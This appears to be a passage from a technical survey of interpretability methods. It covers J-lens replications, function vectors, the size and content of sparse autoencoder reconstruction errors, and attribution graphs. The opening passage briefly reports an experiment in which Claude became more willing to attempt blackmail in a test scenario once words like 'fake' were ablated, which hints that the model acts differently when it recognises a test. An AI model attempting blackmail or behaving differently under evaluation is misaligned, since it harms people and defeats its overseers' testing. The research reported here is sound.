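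Nanda is less sure of the paper's finer claims about the structure of this space, such as its capacity and the layers it occupies, since some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models. Nanda also doubts an experiment in which ablating words like "fake" and "fictional" made Claude more willing to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The ablation might simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, and what it writes early in a response affects what it does later. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some important things and raise many false alarms.

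With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens averaged over 25 texts. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
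| Intermediate concepts in prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Unstated associations | Poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because related words ranked high |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result matters most here. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is good evidence that the model identifies the intermediate first. The Qwen result doesn't support this, but Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Perhaps Qwen could get from "champagne" to a general direction for Frenchness, add a direction for capital cities and arrive at "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model. Nanda doesn't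 describe any experiments that split concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, or that use the clamp, so the evidence for those results comes only from Claude.

The team also found an example of the vocabulary problem in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous text, including a line of verse that could have been prose until the line break. Shortly afterwards, the lens showed "song" or "poem".

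When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it became worse at recognizing wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs and missed the pun. But ablating the tokens had little effect, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that the J-lens can't show because no single token names them.

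### Function vectors

A different line of evidence comes from vectors that make a model perform a task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took prompts that ask for, say, the capital of a country, and recorded the hidden state at the last token with and without worked examples in the prompt. The difference between the two averages is a function vector:

FV = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

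Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and first letters, each with eight phrasings. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which gave 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as working if accuracy was above 10%. The logit lens counted as working if, at some layer, the right answer was among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases.

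| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps between steering and the logit lens was for capitals in the base version of Llama. Steering reached 88% with the best phrasing and 67% on average, while the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through directions that the unembedding can't decode.

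The comparison doesn't establish this, because Nadaf applied the logit lens only to hidden states from runs without the steering function vector. In those runs, Llama gave the right capital just 8% of the time, so there may have been no answer to decode.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. The share of answers readable with the lens rose from 1% to 92% for object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, but never exceeded 8% for capitals in Llama. The Llama result is weaker evidence for a hidden route than it appears, because steering and the lens were scored differently. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five or so generated tokens, while the lens score required the answer's first token to be readable at the end of the prompt.

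At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own scores for the next token. If Nadaf included that layer, as in the unsteered test, the lens would have shown any capital the model was about to output. The steered model probably often produced a space or some other token first, so applying the lens one token later might have revealed the capital.

Stronger decoders closed some of the gaps. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each coordinate, closed 1 of 14 (Nadaf counted 14 gaps rather than 10 for this test). A small neural network trained on the unsteered states closed 5 of 10. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the logit lens recovered 8% of the answers and the network recovered 91%, while a control network trained on shuffled labels reached 35%. Most of the remaining gaps involved object colours, where the control did at least as well as the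 real network because there are few colours to guess from. These results show that a hidden state can contain an answer that the logit lens misses, but not that the model uses it in that form.

The function vectors provide better evidence. Nadaf applied the logit lens to them and found mostly meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. The absence of answers isn't surprising, since an instruction to name capitals needn't contain any particular capital, but a reader couldn't tell the task from such fragments either.

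Like the dark-space swaps that disrupted copying in Qwen3-8B, this shows that directions with almost no readable content in the logit lens can strongly affect what a model does. The J-lens might reveal more in these directions, since it accounts for the effects of later layers, but Nadaf didn't test it. Function vectors also work best when added in early layers, where the J-lens shows little that people can interpret.

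## How large is the error of sparse autoencoders, and what is in it?

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google and Alibaba released in 2025 and 2026 miss between 5% and 33% of the variance in ordinary hidden states at the layers researchers have measured. Some of this error consists of features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest is harder to identify, and enlarging the SAE may never remove it.

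### Why sparsity forces an error

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which adds the features up:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, b is the constant offset, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the TopK design, which Alibaba's Qwen team used for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), σ keeps only the k largest strengths. In the JumpReLU design, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2, σ keeps a strength only if it exceeds that feature's own threshold.

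Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. A TopK SAE already has a fixed limit on active features, but a JumpReLU SAE needs a penalty to keep their number low. The standard loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

McDougall and colleagues instead penalize the squared distance from a target number, but the effect is similar.

With such a penalty, even a perfect dictionary leaves an error. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of six features at right angles to each other, with strengths of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the dictionary contains all six. If λ is 2, including the feature of strength 3 lowers the squared error by 9 and raises the penalty by 2, so the loss falls. Including a feature of strength 1 lowers the squared error by only 1, so the loss rises. The best solution therefore uses only the two strongest features and leaves the other four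 in the error. The squared error is 4, which is 11% of the state's squared length.

A smaller λ would shrink the error but allow more active features, which would make the result harder to read, as with the J-lens.

### Current figures

Delisle and Tan tested published SAEs on Wikipedia text. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, they left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For Qwen3-8B, the table leaves out extreme activations, which Alibaba also left out in training.

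| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Active features | FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 22 | 16.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 21 | 15.4% | 33.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
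| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 50 | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 30 | 65,536 | 100 | 24.2% | 26.2% |

In these SAEs, the number of active features affects the error more than the size of the dictionary does. At the three layers of Gemma 3 1B that Delisle and Tan tested, going from about 20 active features to about 60 cut the FVU by 22% to 27% of its value, while quadrupling the dictionary cut it by only 7% to 18%. In the middle of the model, the error outside the dominant direction is more than twice the overall FVU, which implies that this direction accounts for slightly over half of the variance.

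The newer SAEs don't clearly improve on those from 2024. By the same measurements, Google's first Gemma Scope misses 12% to 29% of the variance in Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope misses 32% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the models differ, and some hidden states may be harder to reconstruct.

Published figures can also understate the error of SAEs in practice. Alibaba trained most of its SAEs on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied one of these SAEs to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, on questions that the model had refused or answered wrongly. The SAE explained only about 50% of the variance in the last layer. We can't tell how much of the unexplained variance comes from the change of model and how much from the unusual questions. McDougall and colleagues addressed the change of model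 by continuing to train their SAEs on conversations with the instruction-tuned Gemma models.

Measurements on similar SAEs can also differ. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 34% for a Qwen3-8B SAE with 100 active features at layer 31, compared with the 24% that Delisle and Tan found at layer 30. The choice of text, tokens and formula may contribute more to this gap than the one-layer difference. The 2026 paper also reports an error of about 14% for SAEs with 16,384 features on two larger Gemma 3 models.

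### Predicting the error from the hidden state

If the error were random noise, nothing in the hidden state would predict it. Engels and colleagues tested this on 329 SAEs from 2024, for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 hidden states and left out the first 200 positions of each text, which SAEs find easier to rebuild. They then fitted two linear regressions to 150,000 of the states and tested them on the others:

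e ≈ Bh + c

‖e‖² ≈ a · h + c′

The matrix B predicts the error vector itself, while the vector a predicts only its squared length.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and an SAE reproduces x but always returns 0 for y. Its error is (0, y), which is easy to predict because it is a linear function of the state. If the SAE instead reproduces y but rounds x to the nearest whole number, its error rises and falls repeatedly as x grows, and a linear regression would predict almost none of it.

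Real errors lie between these cases. The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Engels and colleagues summarize this as about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length. The length measures how badly an SAE does on a token, but two errors of equal length can point in unrelated directions, so predicting the length doesn't identify what is missing.

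The predicted error had a cosine of around 0.5 with the hidden state, which suggests that the regression was predicting more than the shrinkage in Gemma Scope's reconstructions. These are about 10% shorter than the states they rebuild. If the regression were predicting only this shrinkage, the predicted error would be nearly parallel to the hidden state, with a cosine close to 1.

They attribute the error's predictable length to features that SAEs have not learned. Suppose the error contains two features at right angles, one with a strength of either 0 or 2 and the other with a strength of either 0 or 3. When both are active, the error is (2, 3) and its squared length is 13. The inner product of the error with the vector a = (2, 3) is also 13. When only one feature is active, the inner product with a still equals the squared length, which is 4 or 9. The squared length of a sum of such features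 is therefore linear in the state. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction would be less accurate, but it should still work reasonably well.

### A curve with a floor

The regression splits the error into a linear part, Bh + c, and a nonlinear part, which is whatever the regression fails to predict. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, among SAEs with about 60 active features, the nonlinear part accounted for about 12.2% of the variance whatever the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total, for a dictionary of W features, is

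FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The exponent is negative, so the second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. Because it shrinks, the researchers attribute it to absent features, which a small dictionary has no room for. Nonlinear error makes up 12.2 percentage points of the 18.6% floor, and the other 6.4 points are linear error that doesn't shrink.

| Features in the dictionary | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
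|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 20.2% |

The largest SAE in the study had about a million features, so the last row is an extrapolation. On the same curve, reaching an FVU of 19% would take about 850 million features.

An earlier fit from OpenAI has the same shape. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the FVU of SAEs for GPT-4 follows 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The formula gives an FVU of 24% for an SAE trained with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and still 15% for one trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

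If the floor in Gemma is real, SAEs of this design with about 60 active features will always miss at least 18.6% of the variance at that layer, however large the dictionary is. The fit doesn't prove that the floor exists, because it depends on the formula the researchers chose and uses only seven dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to a million features. The formula 0.70 × W^(−0.084), which has no floor, stays within one percentage point of their curve over that whole range. At a billion features, it predicts that 12% of the variance is missed, while theirs predicts 19%. Very precise measurements could distinguish the two formulas, but the SAEs also differed slightly in their number of active features, which affects the FVU as well.

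The floor also applies only under particular conditions. The nonlinear error falls when SAEs use more active features, and at some other layers it seems to fall slightly as the dictionary grows. A different training method or a narrower range of text might lower it further.

### Features too rare to learn

The most hopeful explanation of the error is that it contains ordinary features too rare for the dictionary to include. If so, a larger dictionary, or one trained on text where those features are common, should turn the error into readable features.

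SAEs certainly miss some features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby note in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). The absent features in the Gemma curve also support this explanation.

Engels and colleagues looked for more such features by training new SAEs on the error. They started with an SAE with about 16,000 features, whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained one new SAE on each half. The SAE for the linear half missed 54% of its variance and the one for the nonlinear half missed 59%, so neither half looks like a simple collection of sparse features. A language model also wrote descriptions of the new features and used them to predict where the features would activate. Its scores were about five percentage points higher for the linear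 half. This fits the idea that the linear half contains more unlearned features, but the gap is small.

Larger SAEs mostly have their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, which also counts against rare features as the main explanation. If a missing feature caused a large error on some token, that error should drop sharply once a larger SAE learns the feature. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same.

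### Training on a single domain

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions, mostly from medical exams, with around 50 million tokens in total. They took hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used the same dictionary sizes as Gemma Scope, from about 16,000 to a million features. A medical SAE can use features for diseases and symptoms that a general SAE of the same size needs for other subjects, such as poetry and computer code.

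The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope at every level of sparsity. Their errors were also less linearly predictable, as expected if the SAEs had learned previously absent features. The new features included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

The formula doesn't seem to favour the medical SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues used the variance of the error, which leaves out constant errors. Gemma Scope probably makes some constant errors on medical text, because it was trained on very different data.

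The format of the data is a bigger concern. The researchers put every question into a uniform layout, and most were multiple choice, so part of the improvement could come from fitting this layout rather than from learning medical features. Comparing these SAEs with ones trained on equally uniform questions about another subject would help separate the two effects.

The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained still have an error, most of it nonlinear, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. An SAE for one domain is also of limited use to a developer who doesn't know in advance which subjects a model's hidden states will represent. The results suggest that the size of the error depends on the data as well as the model, so the error floor in Gemma may come partly from training the SAEs on general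 text.

### Mistakes by the encoder

An SAE can also contain the right feature but give it the wrong strength. The encoder computes each strength by applying a linear function to the state and then a threshold, which can't fully separate overlapping features. Suppose three features in a plane point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). A linear function that is zero on the first two is zero everywhere in the plane, so one that responds to the third must also respond to at least one of the others.

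To test how much this matters, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower step-by-step search that researchers also use to decompose states into J-lens vectors. With the same number of active features, the total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the search mostly corrected simple errors, such as feature strengths that were too low.

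This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the nonlinear error. They model the error as

e = absent features + dense structure + mistakes

Dense structure is anything in the state that isn't a sum of a few directions. The mistakes are errors in the strengths and directions of features the SAE has learned. They expect the linear error to consist mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes.

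The researchers tested this method on artificial states with a known composition, which they made by passing a real SAE's reconstructions through the same SAE again. They added random noise to the input to imitate dense structure, added noise to the output to imitate mistakes, and removed features from the dictionary to imitate absent features. The method's estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. However, the method failed when the artificial states were built from random vectors instead of SAE features. It therefore depends on the assumption that real states have a structure similar to SAE reconstructions, which is itself partly in question.

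If the nonlinear error consists of mistakes, a better search should have reduced it. Gradient pursuit, which never reconsiders a feature it has chosen, may also pick the wrong features. The dictionary's directions could be slightly wrong, which no encoder can repair. Or the nonlinear error may not consist of mistakes. A slow search that can revise its choices would test whether gradient pursuit picks the wrong features.

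Features elsewhere in the model can predict a small part of an SAE's error. At layer 20, SAEs for the components that feed into the layer predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error.

### Dense and curved structure

Sparse codes also fit some kinds of structure badly. If a model used 200 directions a little for every token, an SAE with 60 active features could never cover them all, however large its dictionary, but a linear regression could easily reproduce them. Such dense structure would explain the 6.4% of linear error that remains at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B after the dictionary has grown. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* offers a similar explanation for the floor in GPT-4.

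Curved structure, such as the circular representations in Mistral and Llama, causes a different problem. Suppose an SAE has seven features spaced evenly around a circle and uses one at a time. It reconstructs points between features imperfectly, so the average FVU around the circle is 6.4%. With 14 features, the FVU falls to 1.7%. But four features, pointing in both directions along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly if two can be active at once.

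So an SAE can represent a circle, but it needs either many features or more features active at once. This also makes a falling FVU ambiguous, because a larger dictionary may reduce the error by dividing a circle it already represents more finely, without adding any new concept. Some of the absent features in the Gemma curve could be these finer divisions.

One test is to let an SAE use directions in groups and see whether the error shrinks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions each. Its evidence for multidimensional structure includes clusters of similar features in an ordinary SAE for Mistral-7B. The median cluster had 1.67 features for every dimension needed to cover most of the variation among its features.

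The same paper also divided hidden states into 256 clusters. Sixteen directions chosen separately for each cluster captured 84% of the variance, while 256 directions shared by all the states captured 74.5%. The best directions therefore differ between clusters. Curved structure would produce this result, but so would ordinary sparse features, because states with the same active features would end up in the same cluster.

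### A separate channel for the dense part

The corresponding test for dense structure is to give it a channel of its own. In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a small linear component alongside the SAE:

ĥ = W_dec f + b + UVh

The matrix V reduces the hidden state to 24 numbers, and U turns them back into a vector. These 24 numbers can be active for every token, so the sparse features no longer have to represent what the channel covers.

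At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the channel reduced the number of dense features, which activate on a large share of tokens, by up to 84%. It mostly captured the directions with the most variance and the coordinates with unusually large values. The remaining sparse features became better at detecting particular concepts. These results suggest that ordinary SAEs use many features to approximate a dense component, and that the model depends heavily on this component.

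But fewer dense features don't necessarily mean a smaller error. McDougall and colleagues removed them another way, by penalizing features that activate too often, which eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. If the hidden states do have a dense component, the SAE must now represent it with rarer features or leave it in the error.

Delisle and Tan measured the reconstruction error for a simpler version of the separate channel, with just one direction. They removed the dominant direction from the hidden states, trained an SAE on the rest and then added the direction back. The error outside that direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The gain comes partly from tokens with massive activations. On these tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features in ordinary SAEs were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction in three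 of the models.

A separate channel also gives the readout extra numbers, which could reduce the error on their own. To control for this, Delisle and Tan removed one active feature to offset the one number they had added. Almost all of the improvement remained in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. The dominant direction therefore does interfere with the sparse features, but removing it leaves most of the error. A channel with 24 directions might absorb more, especially of the linear error that larger dictionaries don't remove.

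Even then, the hidden state would not become easier to interpret by the same amount. The FVU counts everything in the channel as explained, but the channel's 24 numbers are active together and have no individual names, so someone would still have to work out what they represent.

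## Does the model depend on what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

Language models depend on what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to reconstruct. Removing it at one layer lowers accuracy modestly on ordinary text, but removing it from most layers of Gemma 2 2B almost destroys the model's ability to choose between singular and plural verbs. It is harder to tell how much of the damage comes from missing information and how much from hidden states unlike any the model normally has.

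### Replacing the hidden state

The basic test replaces a hidden state h with its reconstruction ĥ, which deletes the error e, and measures the rise in loss. Delisle and Tan ran this test on Wikipedia text in the middle layer of each of nine models, using SAEs they had trained with 64 active features. They then repeated it with SAEs that handle the dominant direction through a separate channel.

| Model | Variance missed outside the dominant direction | Cost (nats) | Cost with a separate channel (nats) |
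|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 11.6% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 15.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.2% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.7% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

An increase in loss of 0.08 nats raises perplexity by 8%, and an increase of 0.238 raises it by 27%. The increase doesn't track the size of the error. Pythia-70M has the smallest error in the table but a larger increase than every model except Pythia-6.9B. The overall FVU predicts the increase even less well. It is 0.04% for Qwen and about 6% for Gemma 2 9B, yet the replacement raises the loss more in Qwen.

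The separate channel reduced the damage by 44% in Qwen, but by no more than 11% in any other model. Much of the damage in Qwen therefore came from how the SAE handled one very large direction, not from concepts missing from its dictionary.

### Missing information or an unfamiliar state?

Replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction can raise the loss even if no information is lost. Suppose a model stores the same number in two coordinates, so that every hidden state has the form (x, x), and an SAE returns (x, 0). The reconstruction still contains the number, but if a later neuron responds to the difference between the coordinates, which is normally zero, it will now activate and may disrupt the output.

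In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 Small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, and Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological". The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the state at only one token position, so it didn't come from errors building up along the text. It also didn't come from the reconstructions having smaller norms than the original states.

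The random points turned out to be a weak baseline. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary and where the model is less sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with edits along

d = h_1 − h_2

where h_1 and h_2 are hidden states from two other tokens, or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states. They avoided a baseline from earlier work, which moved h towards another state, because that also subtracts part of h itself and does extra damage.

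Edits along d changed the output about as much as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6, the layer studied most, but varied considerably between layers. On average, an SAE error does about as much harm as an equal amount of ordinary variation between hidden states. This result makes the errors look less strange, but not harmless. We would expect it if the SAE were dropping ordinary content that the model uses.

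There is also some direct evidence that GPT-2 responds to reconstructions much as it does to real states. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved hidden states step by step towards another real state, or towards the SAE reconstruction of that state. The output began to change sharply at almost the same point in both cases. The model responded slightly less to the reconstructions, which suggests that they had lost some information.

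These are averages, and individual tokens differ widely. When Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random alternatives each, many degraded the model's output about as much as a typical alternative, and some degraded it far more. Engels and colleagues separated the error into linear and nonlinear parts, and a sharper test would be to restore each part separately. If only the nonlinear part returned the output to normal, the error might matter mainly because it keeps the hidden state similar to those the model usually produces.

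### Errors in a grammar circuit

Loss on ordinary text can hide damage to a particular ability. Marks and colleagues had found that SAE errors were important in their diagrams of how models choose verb forms, and other researchers followed this up in Gemma 2 2B. They used sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls" and not with "assistants". They measured performance as

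faithfulness = (m_edited − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated)

Here m is the correct verb form's score minus the incorrect form's score. m_full is its value in the unedited model, and m_ablated is its value when every feature and error is set to its average over all the sentences. An edit that leaves m unchanged has a faithfulness of 1.

The ratio becomes erratic when the model has little preference between the two forms, because the denominator is close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which the model strongly preferred the correct form. A circuit of about 1,000 features and errors scored 0.83 on all the sentences but 0.53 on the ones they kept, where it worked about half the time and failed almost completely otherwise.

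The researchers then left all the features in place and set only the errors to their averages. They did this at the last token, in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell from 1 to 0.13.

They suspected that the errors contained intermediate steps in the computation of a "plural subject" feature, which the SAE detects at layer 18. If so, resetting that feature to its undisturbed value should repair the damage. Resetting it alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

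The errors therefore seem to influence the verb mostly through features that an SAE can read a few layers later. Similarly, later layers in Claude converted most of the effective edits outside the J-space into J-lens coordinates.

The errors in neighbouring layers also seem partly redundant. Removing them from a few adjacent early layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, while removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3.

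The later layers may still have failed to compute their features only because the edited states were unlike those they normally process, in which case restoring the features bypassed that problem. Swapping errors between sentences gives better evidence. When the researchers took the errors from a sentence with a singular subject and inserted them into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, the verb form that fitted the sentence the errors came from became more likely. General damage would not be expected to favour that form, so the errors probably carry information about the subject's number.

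The same project trained linear probes on SAE errors, using statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan". The probes had to detect simple properties, such as whether the statement was true, and combinations, such as whether exactly one of two properties held. At first, probes trained on the error alone beat probes trained on the full hidden state, but this was because the training method was poorly tuned. With ordinary logistic regression, probes trained on the full state did best.

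Probes on the reconstruction were also highly accurate in the first set of experiments. The error contains these facts in a form that probes can read, but most of this information is also in the reconstruction. A direction from a truth probe trained on the error was less effective at pushing the model towards or away from answering "True".

### Errors in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend this kind of diagram to whole computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. The paper's cross-layer transcoders also let each feature contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward networks. A transcoder's error is the difference between the actual and predicted feed-forward output, so it is not the same quantity as an SAE's error on the hidden state.

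Replacing every feed-forward network in an 18-layer model with transcoder features produced a model that chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors at each layer can compound because they distort the inputs to later transcoders.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the error at each layer and position, add it back as a fixed vector, and hold the attention patterns constant. The outputs then match the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because any other input would have different errors.

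In the graph, an error is a node with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. The graph shows what an error influences, but not what it represents or how the model computed it. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that affect the output more.

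Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error. The feature gets 70% of its own input from a token and 30% from another error. Then

replacement = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.81

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for partly explained paths. Replacement tends to fall as paths get longer, since one error anywhere on a path disqualifies it.

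*Cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, a summary of this work, reports that the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, around 0.8 for replacement and around 0.95 for completeness. Smaller graphs that a person can read tend to score lower. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reduced graphs of how Gemma 2 2B recalls capital cities averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness.

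The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* miss 20% to 30% of the variance, but errors supply only about 5% of the weighted input in the graphs. The missing part seems to matter less to these outputs than you would expect from its size, which is the opposite of what happened with verb agreement in Gemma.

But high scores have limits as evidence. The graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, so the scores don't count any influence that errors have on attention patterns. Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with better explanations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations and found that they rose with the number of turns. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but the cause is unknown.

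A graph can misrepresent the model's steps even when it has no reconstruction error. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a circuit with two separate steps that a cross-layer transcoder reproduces perfectly in one. Because training favors having few active features, skipping the intermediate step gives a lower loss than representing it. The graph would then omit that step without showing an error.

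### The dense component

Some of what SAEs handle badly is not in their reconstruction error. Deng and colleagues added a dense channel of 24 numbers to an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and tested what happens when the model loses that channel's content.

| What they removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The dense component | Loss rises to about 7.5 times its normal value |
| The 24 directions with the most variance | Loss rises to about 2.8 times its normal value |
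| The 787 SAE features most aligned with the component | Loss rises to about 2.9 times its normal value |
| The dense component, when classifying questions by topic | Accuracy falls from 98.7% to chance |
| 2,048 SAE features aligned with topic, in the same task | Accuracy hardly changes |

The 24 directions with the most variance are almost the same, geometrically, as the dense component, yet removing them does far less harm.

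However, such a large increase in loss probably reflects a general breakdown. Delisle and Tan measured a normal loss of 3.1 nats for this model on Wikipedia text, and 7.5 times that is about 23 nats. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of 12.5 nats. Without the component, the model seems to assign high probability to wrong tokens. Since the channel absorbs the coordinates with unusually large values, removing it may disrupt the attention sinks, as removing massive activations does in other models.

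The topic result is more specific because it shows that the component also contains information about the text. Removing thousands of topic-related features didn't erase that information, so the SAE must spread it over many others. Someone who inspected or removed only the features labelled with a topic would miss most of the ways the SAE represents that topic.

Sun and colleagues found that this density comes from the model, not from how SAEs are trained. They removed the space covered by an SAE's dense features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had few dense features, but it should have had about as many as the first if training caused the density.

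### When better reconstruction doesn't help

For a small error, the change in loss is approximately

loss with ĥ − loss with h ≈ g · (ĥ − h)

where g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. Squared error takes no account of g, so an SAE trained to minimize it has no particular reason to preserve the directions that matter most to the loss.

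*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* shows that variance explained can be misleading when comparing SAEs across models. It reports SAEs with eight active features for the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The larger model's SAE missed 4% of the variance, compared with 19% for the smaller model's. But inserting its reconstructions raised the loss by 77%, compared with 66% in the smaller model.

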